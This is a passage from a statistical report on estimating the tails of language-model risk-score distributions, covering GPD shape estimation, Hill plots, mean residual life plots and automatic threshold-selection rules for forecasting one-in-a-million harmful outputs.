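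Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, say this failure rarely matters in applications, where estimates are seldom below −0.3. Risk scores with a ceiling are an exception. Zhou's estimate of −1.01 for Mistral-Nemo's toxicity probabilities is well outside the range where the usual standard errors apply, though the estimate of −0.18 from the logits is within it.

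Even when ξ is only slightly negative, the upper limit is hard to estimate. Belzile and Davison fitted the GPD to the lifetimes of 3,836 Italians who had reached age 105. They estimated ξ as −0.04 (standard error 0.02) and the upper limit to human life as 142 years (95% interval 128 to 214). With thresholds above 107 years, the data did not rule out an exponential tail, which has no limit. An evaluator with 100 exceedances should be even more careful about claiming that a risk score cannot exceed some level.

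### The standard error of ξ

Drees and colleagues prove that, for ξ above −1/2 and with k growing slowly enough to make the bias negligible, √k·(ξ̂ − ξ) approaches a normal distribution with variance (1 + ξ)², where ξ̂ is the estimate. The standard error is therefore

(1 + ξ)/√k

For an exponential tail, this gives the following values. The last column is 1.96 standard errors, the smallest estimate that would differ significantly from zero at the 95% level.

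| Exceedances k | Standard error at ξ = 0 | Smallest estimate that excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An estimate of ξ̂ = 0.2 differs significantly from zero at the 5% level only with at least about 96 exceedances, and an estimate of 0.1 only with at least about 384. In an evaluation with 2,000 prompts, these are the top 5% and the top 19% of the scores, and the top 19% may include many scores from the bulk of the distribution. These counts use the standard error at ξ = 0, as a test of an exponential tail would. A confidence interval centred on the estimate uses the larger standard error (1 + ξ̂)/√k, and would need about 138 and 465 exceedances to exclude zero.

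Even with these counts, the test can miss a heavy tail. If the true shape is 0.2 and k is 96, it will miss the tail in about half of all samples, because the estimate will fall below 0.2. Showing that two models have different shapes requires even more data, for reasons given in the section on language-model scores.

### Why Hill's estimate is less noisy

For a power law with ξ = 0.2 and 50 exceedances, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is 0.17 for GPD maximum likelihood and 0.028 for the Hill estimator. GPD maximum likelihood would need 36 times as many exceedances to match the Hill estimator's precision.

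The Hill estimator is precise because it assumes b = 1/u, which fixes the scale at σ = ξu and leaves only ξ to estimate. This assumption is correct if the scores follow an exact power law measured from zero, but otherwise it introduces bias. For example, if all 2,000 scores follow a GPD that starts at zero with ξ = 0.2, the Hill estimate with k = 50 will average about 0.34, with a standard error of about 0.05, so its 95% interval will usually exclude the true value.

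Hill's RMSE in this example is still no larger than that of the GPD fit (about 0.14 against 0.17). However, most of Hill's error is bias, which the reported interval does not account for, while most of the GPD's error is noise, which its interval is meant to cover.

### From the shape to the forecast

To see what this noise does to a forecast, suppose an evaluation has 2,000 scores, the evaluator uses the top 50, and the target is the level that one score in a million exceeds. The ratio k/(np) in the formula for the level is then 25,000. The standard error at ξ = 0 is 0.14, so three estimates one standard error apart give these levels:

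| Estimate of ξ | One-in-a-million level above the threshold |
|---|---|
| −0.14 | 5.4σ |
| 0 | 10.1σ |
| 0.14 | 22.3σ |

At 1.96 standard errors, the range widens to between 3.4σ and 56σ.

The table holds σ fixed, which slightly exaggerates the uncertainty. The estimates of ξ and σ have a correlation of −0.71 when ξ is zero, because a lighter tail with a larger scale and a heavier tail with a smaller scale can fit the same excesses. When the estimate of ξ is 0.14 too high, the estimate of σ is on average 14% too low. Allowing for this narrows the range in the table from 5.4σ–22.3σ to about 6.2σ–19.2σ, where σ is now the true scale, but the upper forecast is still about three times the lower one.

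### The shape at a finite threshold

Because most tails only approach their limiting form, the shape that a GPD fit estimates also depends on the threshold.

The reciprocal hazard r(y) is the probability of exceeding a level y divided by the density at y. For an exact GPD, r is a straight line with slope ξ. For other distributions it is a curve, and its slope at the threshold u, r′(u), is called the penultimate shape. This slope approaches the limiting ξ as the threshold rises, and a GPD with shape r′(u) usually approximates the distribution of the excesses more closely than one with shape ξ.

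For the normal distribution, the slope works out as r′(y) = y·r(y) − 1. This gives the following values, although the limit is zero.

| Threshold | Penultimate shape of normal scores |
|---|---|
| Top 5% | −0.20 |
| Top 1% | −0.13 |
| Top 0.1% | −0.08 |
| Top one in a million | −0.04 |

The shape from a maximum likelihood fit differs from the penultimate shape because the fit uses all excesses above the threshold, and the slope of r is closer to its limit further out. This is why Belzile and Davison's fits to normal values gave a shape of −0.117 at the top 5%, much nearer to zero than in the table.

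The limit theorem of Drees and colleagues describes the same effect as bias. Let D be the penultimate shape minus the limiting one. In large samples, the estimate of ξ is off on average by

D · (1 + ξ) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + ξ − ρ))

Here ρ plays a similar role to the one in the Hill theory, but D is zero for every exact GPD, unlike the Hill bias. For scores that exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x²), the limiting ξ is 0.5 and ρ is −1. At the 80th percentile, the penultimate shape is 0.375 and the formula predicts an average estimate of 0.46. Belzile and Davison obtained 0.47 from a million exceedances. The formula is less useful for normally distributed scores, where ρ is zero. It then predicts that the estimate will equal the penultimate shape, but the fitted values are far from that at any threshold an evaluator could use.

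A drifting shape parameter makes estimates far beyond the data unreliable. The best-fitting GPD for normally distributed scores above the 95th percentile puts the one-in-a-million level at 4.5, close to the true 4.75. But it also implies that no score can exceed about 5.6, when roughly one in 100 million does. The parameter stability plots in the next section show this drift as a slope.

### Bias in small samples

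Even if the excesses follow the GPD exactly, the estimate of ξ tends to be too low when k is small. Belzile and Davison simulated 13,000 samples for each setting, with 20 to 50 excesses per sample. The errors had a long negative tail, and the median error was negative but moved towards zero as k increased.

Expanding the likelihood equations one step further gives the size of the bias. At ξ = 0, it is about −3/k:

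| Exceedances k | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.15 | 0.22 |
| 50 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| 100 | −0.03 | 0.10 |

The estimate of σ is too high by about 3/k of its value, which only partly offsets the effect on a forecast. In the earlier example with 50 exceedances from an exponential tail, putting the average estimates into the formula gives a one-in-a-million level of 8.0σ instead of 10.1σ, which would make a risk evaluation understate the risk.

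One could subtract an estimate of the bias, but the standard correction requires ξ above −1/3. It also corrects the parameters rather than the forecast, and Belzile and Davison note that no equivalent formula was available for high quantiles.

### L-moments and other estimators

Hydrologists often use L-moments, which summarise a distribution with linear combinations of its ordered values. The first L-moment, λ₁, is the mean. The second, λ₂, is half the average absolute difference between two randomly chosen values. Silva Lomba and Fraga Alves (2019), in *L-moments for automatic threshold selection in extreme value analysis*, give both for the GPD when ξ is below 1:

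λ₁ = σ/(1 − ξ) and λ₂ = σ/((1 − ξ)(2 − ξ))

Dividing the first by the second leaves 2 − ξ, so the estimates need no search:

ξ = 2 − λ₁/λ₂ and σ = λ₁·(1 − ξ)

For the excesses 15, 7, 4, 2 and 1, the mean is 5.8 and the average difference between two of them is 6.6, so λ₂ is 3.3. The estimate of ξ is 0.24, between −0.39 from maximum likelihood and 0.67 from Hill. Five excesses contain too little information to fit a tail, and the disagreement among the three methods reflects this.

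L-moment estimates are less precise than maximum likelihood estimates in large samples but less biased in small ones. For an exponential tail, their standard error is about 1.15/√k, which is 15% larger than with maximum likelihood, and their bias is about −0.67/k. At k = 20, using L-moments instead of maximum likelihood changes the bias from −0.15 to −0.03 and the standard error from 0.22 to 0.26. Silva Lomba and Fraga Alves report that the sample L-moments are often close to normally distributed with as few as 20 observations.

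The method is a poor choice for very heavy tails. Its normal approximation requires a finite variance (ξ below 1/2), and its estimate of ξ can never exceed 1, however heavy the tail. Zhou's estimates of ξ for toxicity probabilities above the 95th percentile were between 0.9 and 1.2, around this limit.

Zhang and Stephens proposed another method in 2009, which replaces the peak of the likelihood with an average. It evaluates the one-dimensional likelihood on a grid of values of b and takes the mean of those values, weighted by their likelihoods. The estimate of ξ is ξ(b) at that mean. The grid stays away from the boundary where the likelihood is infinite, so the method returns an estimate even for samples where a search for the peak fails.

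Software for checking Bayesian models uses a version with a weakly informative prior, which pulls the estimate towards 0.5 as if ten extra observations supported that value. With k exceedances, the adjusted estimate is (k·ξ̂ + 5)/(k + 10). At k = 50, an estimate of zero becomes 0.08 and an estimate of −0.1 becomes zero. At k = 20, an estimate of zero becomes 0.17. The adjustment reduces noise and makes forecasts more cautious, but when an evaluator uses this software on a light-tailed score, part of any positive ξ comes from the prior.

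The elemental percentile method places no restriction on ξ, but *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* (2023) notes that it improves on moment-based methods only when ξ is negative, which is when the tail has an upper limit.

### Intervals that allow for skewness

The usual interval, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is symmetric. Symmetry is a reasonable approximation for ξ when k is large, but a bad one for a distant quantile. In the extrapolation example, raising ξ by one standard error added 12.2σ to the forecast, while lowering it by the same amount removed only 4.7σ.

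A profile-likelihood interval avoids the problem. To build one for the one-in-a-million level, the evaluator rewrites the GPD so that this level replaces σ as a parameter, then finds the ξ that maximizes the likelihood for each candidate level. The 95% interval contains every level whose maximized log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall peak. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) describes the same construction for the shape. The interval can be longer on one side, and it does not depend on whether the evaluator works with the level or its logarithm.

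Belzile and Davison illustrate this with daily rainfall at Maiquetía, Venezuela. From 142 exceedances, they estimated a median of 148 mm for the largest daily total in 50 years. The profile interval ran from 109 to 247 mm, so it extended 39 mm below the estimate and 99 mm above it.

They also tested several kinds of interval in simulations close in size to a model evaluation. Each sample had 1,800 values, and they used the largest 20, 40 or 60 to forecast the maximum of 9,000 values. The upper end of the interval should have been too low in 5% of samples. The symmetric interval's upper end was too low in about 30%, and calculating the interval on a log scale reduced this only to between 20% and 30%. Belzile and Davison conclude that nobody should use such intervals for these forecasts.

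Profile intervals did much better overall, but they tended to be too low, and the true value could lie above the upper end more than twice as often as it should. A more elaborate correction to the profile likelihood fixed most of this at k = 60 and made the intervals about 1.25 times as wide. At k = 20 it overcorrected, and the intervals were between 1.75 and 2 times as wide.

These simulations extrapolated to a sample only five times larger, whereas going from 2,000 prompts to a million is a factor of 500. The main comparison also used data drawn from an exact GPD. The intervals described here do not account for uncertainty from choosing the threshold or bias from a tail that has not yet reached its limiting form.

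### Fixing the shape at zero

Since most of the uncertainty comes from ξ, an evaluator could assume that the tail is exponential and estimate only σ. The estimate of σ is then the average excess, with a standard error of σ/√k. At k = 50, the one-in-a-million forecast is 10.1σ with a standard error of 14%, far smaller than when ξ is also estimated.

Fixing ξ at zero reduces the variance but adds bias if the true shape is not zero. Judged by the error in ξ alone, with 50 exceedances, fixing ξ is more accurate than estimating it when the true value is between about −0.12 and 0.16. Outside that range, the bias outweighs the reduction in variance. The narrow interval does not account for the bias in either case. If the true shape is 0.14, the exponential forecast averages 11.8σ, about half of the correct 22.3σ, and a test on 50 exceedances would usually fail to reject the exponential tail.

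Bias can be large even when a distribution's limiting shape is zero. The lognormal distribution, which describes a score whose logarithm is normal, has a limiting ξ of zero, but Belzile and Davison found a best-fitting shape of 0.26 above the 90th percentile. When they set ξ to zero and took σ as the reciprocal hazard at the threshold, their estimate of the 99.9th percentile was 59% of the true value, compared with 101% for the best-fitting GPD. If σ is instead the average excess, as it would be in practice, the estimate is about 75% of the true value. For a gamma distribution, whose tail is already close to exponential, the three figures are 105%, 100% and 102%, in the same order.

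The errors are larger at one in a million. The next table uses a threshold at the 95th percentile and assumes unlimited data, so the differences are all bias.

| Scores | True level | Forecast with ξ fixed at 0 | Forecast with best-fitting ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.75 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Lognormal | 116 | 42 | about 150 |

The exponential assumption is cautious for normal scores, but for lognormal scores it gives a forecast of about a third of the true level. The best-fitting GPD overestimates that level by about a quarter.

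The two rows describe the same prompts on different scales, since a lognormal score is the exponential of a normal one. Converting the normal-scale forecast of 6.2 to the lognormal scale gives about 480, more than ten times the forecast from fixing ξ at zero on the lognormal scale. An evaluator who fixes ξ at zero therefore has to justify the choice of scale as well as the shape, and 50 exceedances from one evaluation are rarely enough to justify either.

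## Graphs for choosing a threshold

Many analysts choose a threshold by eye. They calculate a quantity at a range of candidate thresholds, plot it, and take the lowest threshold above which the plot looks the way the tail model predicts. The usual plots are the mean residual life plot, the parameter stability plot and the Hill plot. Any of them can reveal a threshold that is far too low. But with a few thousand scores, a plot can look right even when the fitted tail is badly wrong.

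### Mean residual life plots

The mean excess over a level v is the average amount by which the scores above v exceed it. A mean residual life plot shows the mean excess at each level. The name comes from survival studies, where v is an age and the mean excess is the average time that people who reach that age have left to live.

If the excesses over u follow a GPD, their mean is σ/(1 − ξ), the first L-moment from the previous section. Over a higher level v, ξ stays the same and the scale becomes σ + ξ(v − u), so

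mean excess over v = (σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

This is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The slope is 1/3 when ξ is 0.25, zero when ξ is zero, and −1/5 when ξ is −0.25. The standard advice, given in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022), is to choose the lowest threshold above which the plot appears linear.

The derivation requires ξ < 1. Otherwise the true mean excess is infinite, although any sample still has a finite average. The plot becomes hard to use well before that point, because the slope is already 1 at ξ = 0.5 and 9 at ξ = 0.9. When ξ ≥ 0.5, the excesses also have infinite variance, which invalidates the usual confidence intervals around the plotted points.

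Suppose the eleven highest scores in an evaluation are 2.9, 2.3, 2.1, 1.8, 1.7, 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.1. Five scores are above 1.5, with excesses of 1.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so the mean excess over 1.5 is 0.66. The same calculation at other thresholds gives the following values.

| Level | Scores above it | Mean excess | Standard error | Mean excess without the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
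| 1.1 | 10 | 0.645 | 0.17 | 0.517 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.475 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 0.633 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 2.1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Whether the tail appears to have an upper limit depends on the prompt with the highest score. With that score included, the mean excess is almost level for thresholds from 1.1 to 1.8, as it would be for an exponential tail. Without it, the mean excess falls over the same range with a slope of −1/6, which corresponds to ξ = −0.2 and a tail that stops at 4.2.

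If these eleven numbers are logarithms of positive scores, the mean excesses are also Hill estimates, for k = 10, 5, 3 and 2. A Hill plot is therefore a mean residual life plot of the log scores with a different horizontal axis. A level stretch in the Hill plot indicates a power law.

The right-hand end of a mean residual life plot is unreliable for any tail. Between 2.3 and 2.9 in the example, only one score remains above the level, so the mean excess falls from 0.6 to zero. Every such plot that extends to the highest score ends with a similar fall. *Micro-level Reserving for General Insurance Claims using a Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2022) includes a typical plot of insurance payments, which is roughly straight between 32,000 and 60,000 and then drops sharply. The paper attributes the unreliability at high levels to the small number of observations there and sets the threshold at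 32,000, near the 99.5th percentile.

A plot can also be straight over the wrong range. Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary, with exponential scores averaging 1, and 10% are adversarial, with exponential scores averaging 3. The tail is exponential in the limit, because only adversarial prompts produce very high scores. With 2,000 prompts, the expected mean excesses are as follows.

| Level | Scores above it | Mean excess | Standard error |
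|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 346 | 1.59 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 86 | 2.23 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 32 | 2.72 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 14 | 2.92 | 0.78 |

The first four points lie close to a line with a slope of about 1/4, which corresponds to ξ = 0.2. The curve levels off only above 6, where the standard error is too large for the change to be noticeable. A GPD with ξ = 0.2 and the correct mean excess over 4 gives a one-in-a-million level of about 70, twice the true value of 34.5.

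### Parameter stability plots

A parameter stability plot shows the estimate of ξ at each threshold, usually from maximum likelihood, with a confidence interval around it. If the GPD holds above u, the true ξ is the same at every higher threshold, so the plot should be level apart from noise. The scale does change, from σ at u to σ + ξ(v − u) at v. Subtracting ξ times the threshold cancels the change:

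σ + ξ(v − u) − ξv = σ − ξu

Analysts therefore plot the modified scale σ − ξu alongside the shape. If ξ is 0.2 and the scale is 2 at a threshold of 5, the scale at a threshold of 10 is 3, but the modified scale is 1 at both thresholds.

This second plot may add little when the scores are far from zero. If the thresholds are near 105, for example, an error of 0.1 in ξ changes the modified scale by about 10, so the plot of the modified scale is close to a mirror image of the plot of ξ.

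Belzile and Davison point out that stability plots are hard to interpret because the estimates come from overlapping samples. The 120 highest scores include the 100 highest, so for an exact GPD the two estimates of ξ have a correlation of √(100/120), or 0.91. When ξ is zero, each has a standard error of about 0.1, but their difference has a standard error of only 0.04. If the top 100 scores give an estimate that is 0.15 too high, the neighbouring estimates will probably be too high as well, giving the plot a plateau at the wrong value.

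Overlap also makes it easy to miss a real change. Suppose the estimate of ξ is 0.04 from the top 300 scores and −0.04 from the top 400. The 95% intervals are about ±0.11 and ±0.10, so each contains the other estimate. An analyst comparing them would see no conflict. But the difference of 0.08 is nearly three times its standard error of 0.029, which is fairly strong evidence that the shape changes between the two thresholds.

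The intervals on these plots are usually pointwise, so each contains the true value in 95% of samples, but the chance that all of them do is lower. With 2,000 exact GPD scores and 20 thresholds from the 80th to the 99th percentile, at least one interval misses the true ξ in roughly a quarter of samples. If the estimates were independent, this would happen in 64% of samples. An analyst who rejects a threshold because one pointwise interval is inconsistent with the others will therefore reject good thresholds too often. A simultaneous band is wider, so that it contains the true value at every threshold in 95% of samples.

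The drift in shape described in the previous section appears as a slope on the plot when there is enough data, but a few thousand scores are often too few to show it. For normally distributed scores, the best-fitting shape rises by 0.035 between the 90th and 99th percentiles. With 2,000 scores, the standard error at the 99th percentile is about 0.2, nearly six times that change, so the plot looks level at around −0.1 even though the limiting shape is zero.

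A level plot also does not establish that the GPD fits the excesses. Belzile and Davison recommend adding checks that concentrate on the upper tail, such as a quantile-quantile plot, which compares the sorted scores with the values that the fitted model predicts for them. In the insurance study, the stability plot and the mean residual life plot both supported a threshold of 32,000. On the quantile-quantile plot, however, the points left the diagonal above 200,000, and some of the largest payments, which matter most for extrapolation, fell outside the 95% interval.

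### Hill plots

A Hill plot shows the Hill estimate Hₖ against k. The estimate should swing widely at small k, level off near the true ξ, and then drift as lower scores introduce bias.

The left side is rough because adding one score changes the estimate more when k is small. For an exact power law, each extra score adds an independent term to the average, which typically changes the estimate by about ξ/(k + 1), or 9% of ξ at k = 10 and 1% at k = 100. These changes accumulate like the steps of a random walk, so the plot often drifts in one direction or stays near one value by chance. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, prove a large-sample version of this. They approximate the plot by the true ξ, plus ξ times a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) divided by k, plus the bias.

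The scale of the horizontal axis greatly affects how readable the plot is. With 2,000 scores, values of k below 100 take up the first 5% of a linear axis but about 60% of a logarithmic one. The next table shows where the best k from the earlier theory falls, measured from the left edge.

| ρ | Best k, n = 2,000 | Position on ordinary axis | Position on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 200 | 10% | 70% |
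| −1/2 | 67 | 3% | 55% |
| −1/4 | 27 | 1% | 43% |

Drees, de Haan and Resnick call the version with a logarithmic axis the alternative Hill plot. They compare it with the ordinary Hill plot by measuring how much of each plot's width lies close to the true ξ. In large samples the alternative plot does better for heavy tails that satisfy the second-order condition, with the exact power law as the main exception. For an exact power law, the most accurate estimates use nearly all the scores, and these estimates take up most of the width of the ordinary plot. Since an analyst never knows which case applies, they recommend drawing both plots.

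Smoothing is another common aid, and it makes a level stretch easier to find. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) describes a version that replaces the estimate at k with the average of the Hill estimates from k + 1 to rk, where r is a whole number such as 2. The smoothed plot varies less from point to point mainly because its points share even more data, so smoothing adds no information. For an exact power law with r = 2, the smoothed estimate at k = 50 uses the 100 highest scores and has a standard error of 0.11ξ, compared with 0.10ξ for the ordinary Hill estimate from the same scores.

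Some tails produce misleading Hill plots, known as "Hill horror plots", however carefully the analyst draws them. *Flexible Extreme Value Inference And Hill Plots* (2015) cites earlier work that found it almost impossible to determine the tail index from such a plot. A power law with a logarithmic factor is enough to cause the problem. Suppose one score in t exceeds t^0.5 · log t, so that ξ is 0.5. With 2,000 scores, the average Hill estimate is about 0.68 at k = 20, 0.72 at k = 50 and 0.76 at k = 100. These differences are small compared with the noise, so an analyst would probably see a plateau near 0.7. To bring the average within 0.05 of the true value, the threshold would have to be so high that fewer than one score in 100 million exceeds it.

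The Hill plot also cannot rule out a power-law tail, because its estimate of ξ is always positive. For 2,000 exponential scores, where the true ξ is zero, the average estimate is about 0.18 at k = 20 and 0.26 at k = 100. This fits a rule of thumb in *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) to consider other models when the estimate is below 0.3, unless theory gives a clear reason to expect a power law.

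The same paper shows Hill plots for 100 simulated samples of 10,000 values from each of several distributions, with one sample highlighted. An evaluator can similarly simulate 100 samples of 2,000 scores from the fitted tail and draw their Hill plots together to see how often a plateau appears by chance, and at how many different heights.

### How far readers agree

Statisticians often call these plots subjective but seldom measure how much readers disagree. The software guide says that choosing a threshold from them requires subjective judgement, and *Scale-free Networks Well Done* describes reading a highly irregular Hill plot as unavoidably subjective. Neither compares several analysts' readings of the same plot, which would be needed to measure the disagreement.

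The closest evidence comes from single plots that can be read in more than one way. *Estimation of tail risk measures in finance* (2024) applies the usual guideline to a mean residual life plot of daily precipitation at Fort Collins and identifies 0.395, 0.85 and 1.2 as possible thresholds. The highest is about three times the lowest, and nothing in the plot favours one over the others. Careful analysts could therefore disagree widely, but this example doesn't show how often they do.

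Reading plots by eye also takes time. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (Bader, 2016) shows all three plots for the same Fort Collins record, but its main application covers 720 sites along the west coast of the United States. Three plots per site would mean reading 2,160 plots, so Bader uses automatic tests instead. A developer that evaluates several models on dozens of harmful behaviours would have a similar problem.

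### Automating the reading

Some researchers have tried to automate reading the plots. Belzile and Davison review two such attempts, and neither works reliably.

In 2016, Langousis and colleagues automated the mean residual life plot. Their method treats each score as a candidate threshold and fits a straight line to the plotted points above it, excluding the ten highest scores. The fit gives more weight to levels where the excesses vary less, and the method returns the threshold with the smallest weighted mean squared error around the line. This error can be small when the line fits the many precise points at low levels, even if it misses the few at the top. On the Padova rainfall record, the method returned the lowest available threshold, although the fitted line ran below every plotted point above 40 mm. Belzile and Davison conclude that the method often gives unsatisfactory results.

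Danielsson and colleagues automated the choice of k from a Hill plot in 2019. Their rule estimates α = 1/ξ at each k and selects the largest k for which at least 90% of the next m estimates are within 0.3 of the estimate at k. Belzile and Davison object that the rule ignores the correlation between neighbouring estimates and uses a fixed tolerance, although the noise in the estimate depends on both ξ and k. With 100 scores, the standard error of α is 0.1 when α is 1 and 0.5 when α is 5, so a tolerance of 0.3 is three standard errors in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The result also depends on the range of k searched. For the Padova record, the rule selected k = 54 when it searched all the data and k = 20 when Belzile and Davison limited the search to k below 1,000.

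Belzile and Davison also automated the parameter stability plot to mimic common practice in their simulations. Their rule picks the lowest threshold whose confidence interval for ξ contains the estimates from all higher thresholds. It selected very low thresholds unless the shape drifted strongly.

An earlier method by Drees, de Haan and Resnick did better in simulation. It picks the value of ξ that lies within 1.5 estimated standard errors of the alternative Hill plot over the largest share of the plot's width. Unlike a fixed tolerance, this one accounts for the noise at each k. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated samples for each combination of distribution and sample size. For samples of 1,000 values, its RMSE was 8% to 44% higher than that of the best fixed k for five of the six distributions.

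For the sixth, the exact power law, the RMSE was more than three times that of the best fixed k. The best band width in the simulations depended on ρ. A wider band worked better for tails that approach their limit quickly, and a narrower one for tails that approach it slowly. Even a good automatic reading can leave a large error in absolute terms. For a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the RMSE at 1,000 values was 0.10, while the true ξ is 0.25.

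### What a graph can rule out

If the GPD holds above u, it also holds above every higher threshold. There is therefore good evidence that u is too low if the mean residual life plot bends clearly above u, or if the estimates of ξ drift steadily above u by an amount that is large compared with the noise in their differences. The plots are most useful for ruling out thresholds in this way, and an evaluator with 2,000 scores can often exclude those deep in the bulk.

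A plot can look straight or level either because the model holds or because there are too few scores to show that it doesn't, so the plot alone can't confirm the model. In the example with ordinary and adversarial prompts, the evaluator would need about 12,000 prompts before the true curve departed from the misleading line by two standard errors. With 2,000, the evaluator would have no reason to doubt a forecast that is twice the correct value.

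## Automatic threshold rules and what each one optimises

With an automatic rule, a computer chooses the threshold by minimising a quantity or running a series of tests, so a developer can apply the same rule to hundreds of evaluations without reading a plot for each one. But the rules optimise different things, such as the error in ξ, the fit to the exceedances, or the prediction of the highest scores. What a rule optimises largely determines whether it tends to set the threshold too low or too high.

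### Estimated error of the Hill estimator

One approach is to estimate the mean squared error of the Hill estimator at each k and use the k with the smallest error. The formula for the best k needs values of ρ and β. A plug-in rule estimates them from the data:

1. Choose a large number of top scores and use them to estimate ρ and β.
2. Put both estimates into the formula for the best k.
3. Apply Hill's estimator to that many scores.

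The tuning constant is the number of scores used in step 1, so the rule needs one threshold before it can choose another. The rule is also very sensitive to errors in ρ. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) points out that resampling and sequential rules use the estimate of ρ only in a multiplicative constant. The plug-in rule also uses it in the exponent of n. With β = 1, if the true ρ is −1 but the estimate is −1/2, k falls from 200 to 67 in a sample of 2,000, and from 12,600 to 1,500 in a sample of a million.

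In 1990 Hall proposed estimating the error by resampling. Belzile and Davison give the steps:

1. Calculate the Hill estimate from the n₀ largest scores and treat it as the true ξ.
2. Draw many samples of m scores with replacement, where m is smaller than n, and calculate the Hill estimate at every k in each one.
3. Find the k at which these estimates are closest to the reference value from step 1, in mean squared distance.
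4. Multiply this k by (n/m)^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)) to convert it to the full sample size.

The user has to choose n₀, m and ρ. Belzile and Davison use n₀ = 2√n and m = n^0.955 (89 and 1,420 for 2,000 scores). Hall set ρ to −1. With these settings ρ matters little, since the multiplier in step 4 is 1.26 for ρ = −1 and 1.12 for ρ = −1/4.

The weak point of Hall's rule is its reference value, which is itself biased. If β is 1 and ρ is −1/4, the Hill estimate from the top 89 scores is on average 37% too high. Putting average values into steps 2 to 4 gives a k of about 130, when the best value is 27. If ρ is −1 instead, the reference is only 2% too high and the rule gives about 230, close to the best value of 200. The rule therefore works best on tails that approach a power law quickly, which are also the easiest to estimate.

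The double bootstrap of Danielsson and colleagues (2001) avoids the reference value by comparing two estimators of ξ. One is Hill's. The other, by de Vries, is the average squared log-excess divided by twice the average log-excess. Both equal ξ on average in large samples from an exact power law, so their difference should be near zero. For the six scores in the earlier Hill example they are 0.67 and 0.47. The rule works as follows:

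1. Draw many subsamples of size m₁ and find the k₁ that minimises the average squared difference between the two estimates.
2. Repeat with smaller subsamples, of size m₂ = m₁²/n, to find k₂.
3. Calculate k₁²/k₂, the k that would minimise the difference in the full sample.
4. Multiply by a constant that depends on ρ, to convert this to the best k for the Hill estimator.

Step 3 works because the best k is proportional to some power of the sample size. If the best k for a sample of size m is C·mᵃ, then k₁²/k₂ is C·(m₁²/m₂)ᵃ, which equals C·nᵃ because m₁²/m₂ = n, so you don't need to know a. However, squaring and dividing magnify errors. If k₁ is 10% too high and k₂ is 10% too low, the result is 34% too high. Belzile and Davison warn that the resulting k can be zero or larger than n.

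Step 4 depends on ρ again. It multiplies the result of step 3 by (−ρ/(1−ρ))^(2/(1−2ρ)), which is 0.63 for ρ = −1, 0.33 for ρ = −1/2 and 0.12 for ρ = −1/4. If step 3 gives 300, the Hill estimator should therefore use 189, 100 or 35 scores, depending on ρ. The rule estimates ρ from how k changes with subsample size, but this estimate is noisy too.

SAMSEE, a rule that Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova published in 2021, fixes ρ at −1 instead of estimating it. It has three steps:

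1. Estimate ξ as twice the de Vries estimate minus the Hill estimate.
2. Estimate the bias of the Hill estimator from the difference between Hill estimates averaged over different ranges of k.
3. Combine these into an estimated mean squared error for each k, and choose the smallest.

The bias of de Vries' estimator is A(n/k)/(1−ρ)², compared with A(n/k)/(1−ρ) for Hill's. When ρ is −1, de Vries' bias is half of Hill's, so the combination in step 1 cancels the bias. For other values it cancels only part, leaving a third of Hill's bias when ρ is −1/2 and 60% when ρ is −1/4. The combination also has a standard error about 2.2 times Hill's at the same k. A fixed ρ is usually wrong, but it adds no noise, and Belzile and Davison found that rules which fix it tend to be more robust.

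Some rules increase k until they detect bias, instead of minimising an error. Hill suggested raising k until a test rejects the exponential distribution for the log-excesses. Hall and Welsh showed in 1985 that this typically gives too large a k, because the departure from a power law is gradual. Guillou and Hall's 2001 rule uses a weighted sum of the gaps between log scores, which averages zero for an exact power law. It raises k until the squares of this sum, totalled over a moving window, exceed a critical value. The rule of Boucheron and Thomas, described earlier, is another stopping rule. Stopping rules avoid estimating ρ, but the user has to set the critical value or tolerance.

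All of these rules are designed to estimate ξ accurately, but an evaluator wants an accurate forecast. The two goals are similar for a distant forecast, because it is much more sensitive to ξ than to the threshold. With 2,000 scores and k = 100, an error in ξ has 10.8 times as much effect on the logarithm of the one-in-a-million level as an equal error in the logarithm of the threshold. But in a slowly converging tail, as noted earlier, the shape that matters for the forecast can differ considerably from the limiting ξ.

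### Distance between the scores and the fitted tail

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman proposed a rule in 2009 that is popular for network data. It chooses the threshold at which a power law fits best:

1. For each k, fit a power law to the k largest scores with Hill's estimator.
2. Find the largest vertical gap between the fitted distribution function and the observed one. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.
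3. Choose the k with the smallest distance.

The only setting to tune is the range of k. But a small distance doesn't imply an accurate estimate. If the scores follow an exact power law, the distance at every k is only sampling noise, of order 1/√k. It tends to be smallest when k is large, but by chance the minimum often falls at a smaller k.

Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, calculated how much accuracy this loses. For an exact power law, using every score is best, but in large samples the rule uses fewer than three quarters of them about a quarter of the time, and fewer than half 8.4% of the time. The variance of the estimated exponent, 1/ξ, is 88% higher than with all the scores, and the RMSE is 37% higher. With 1,000 scores, the RMSE is already 36% higher.

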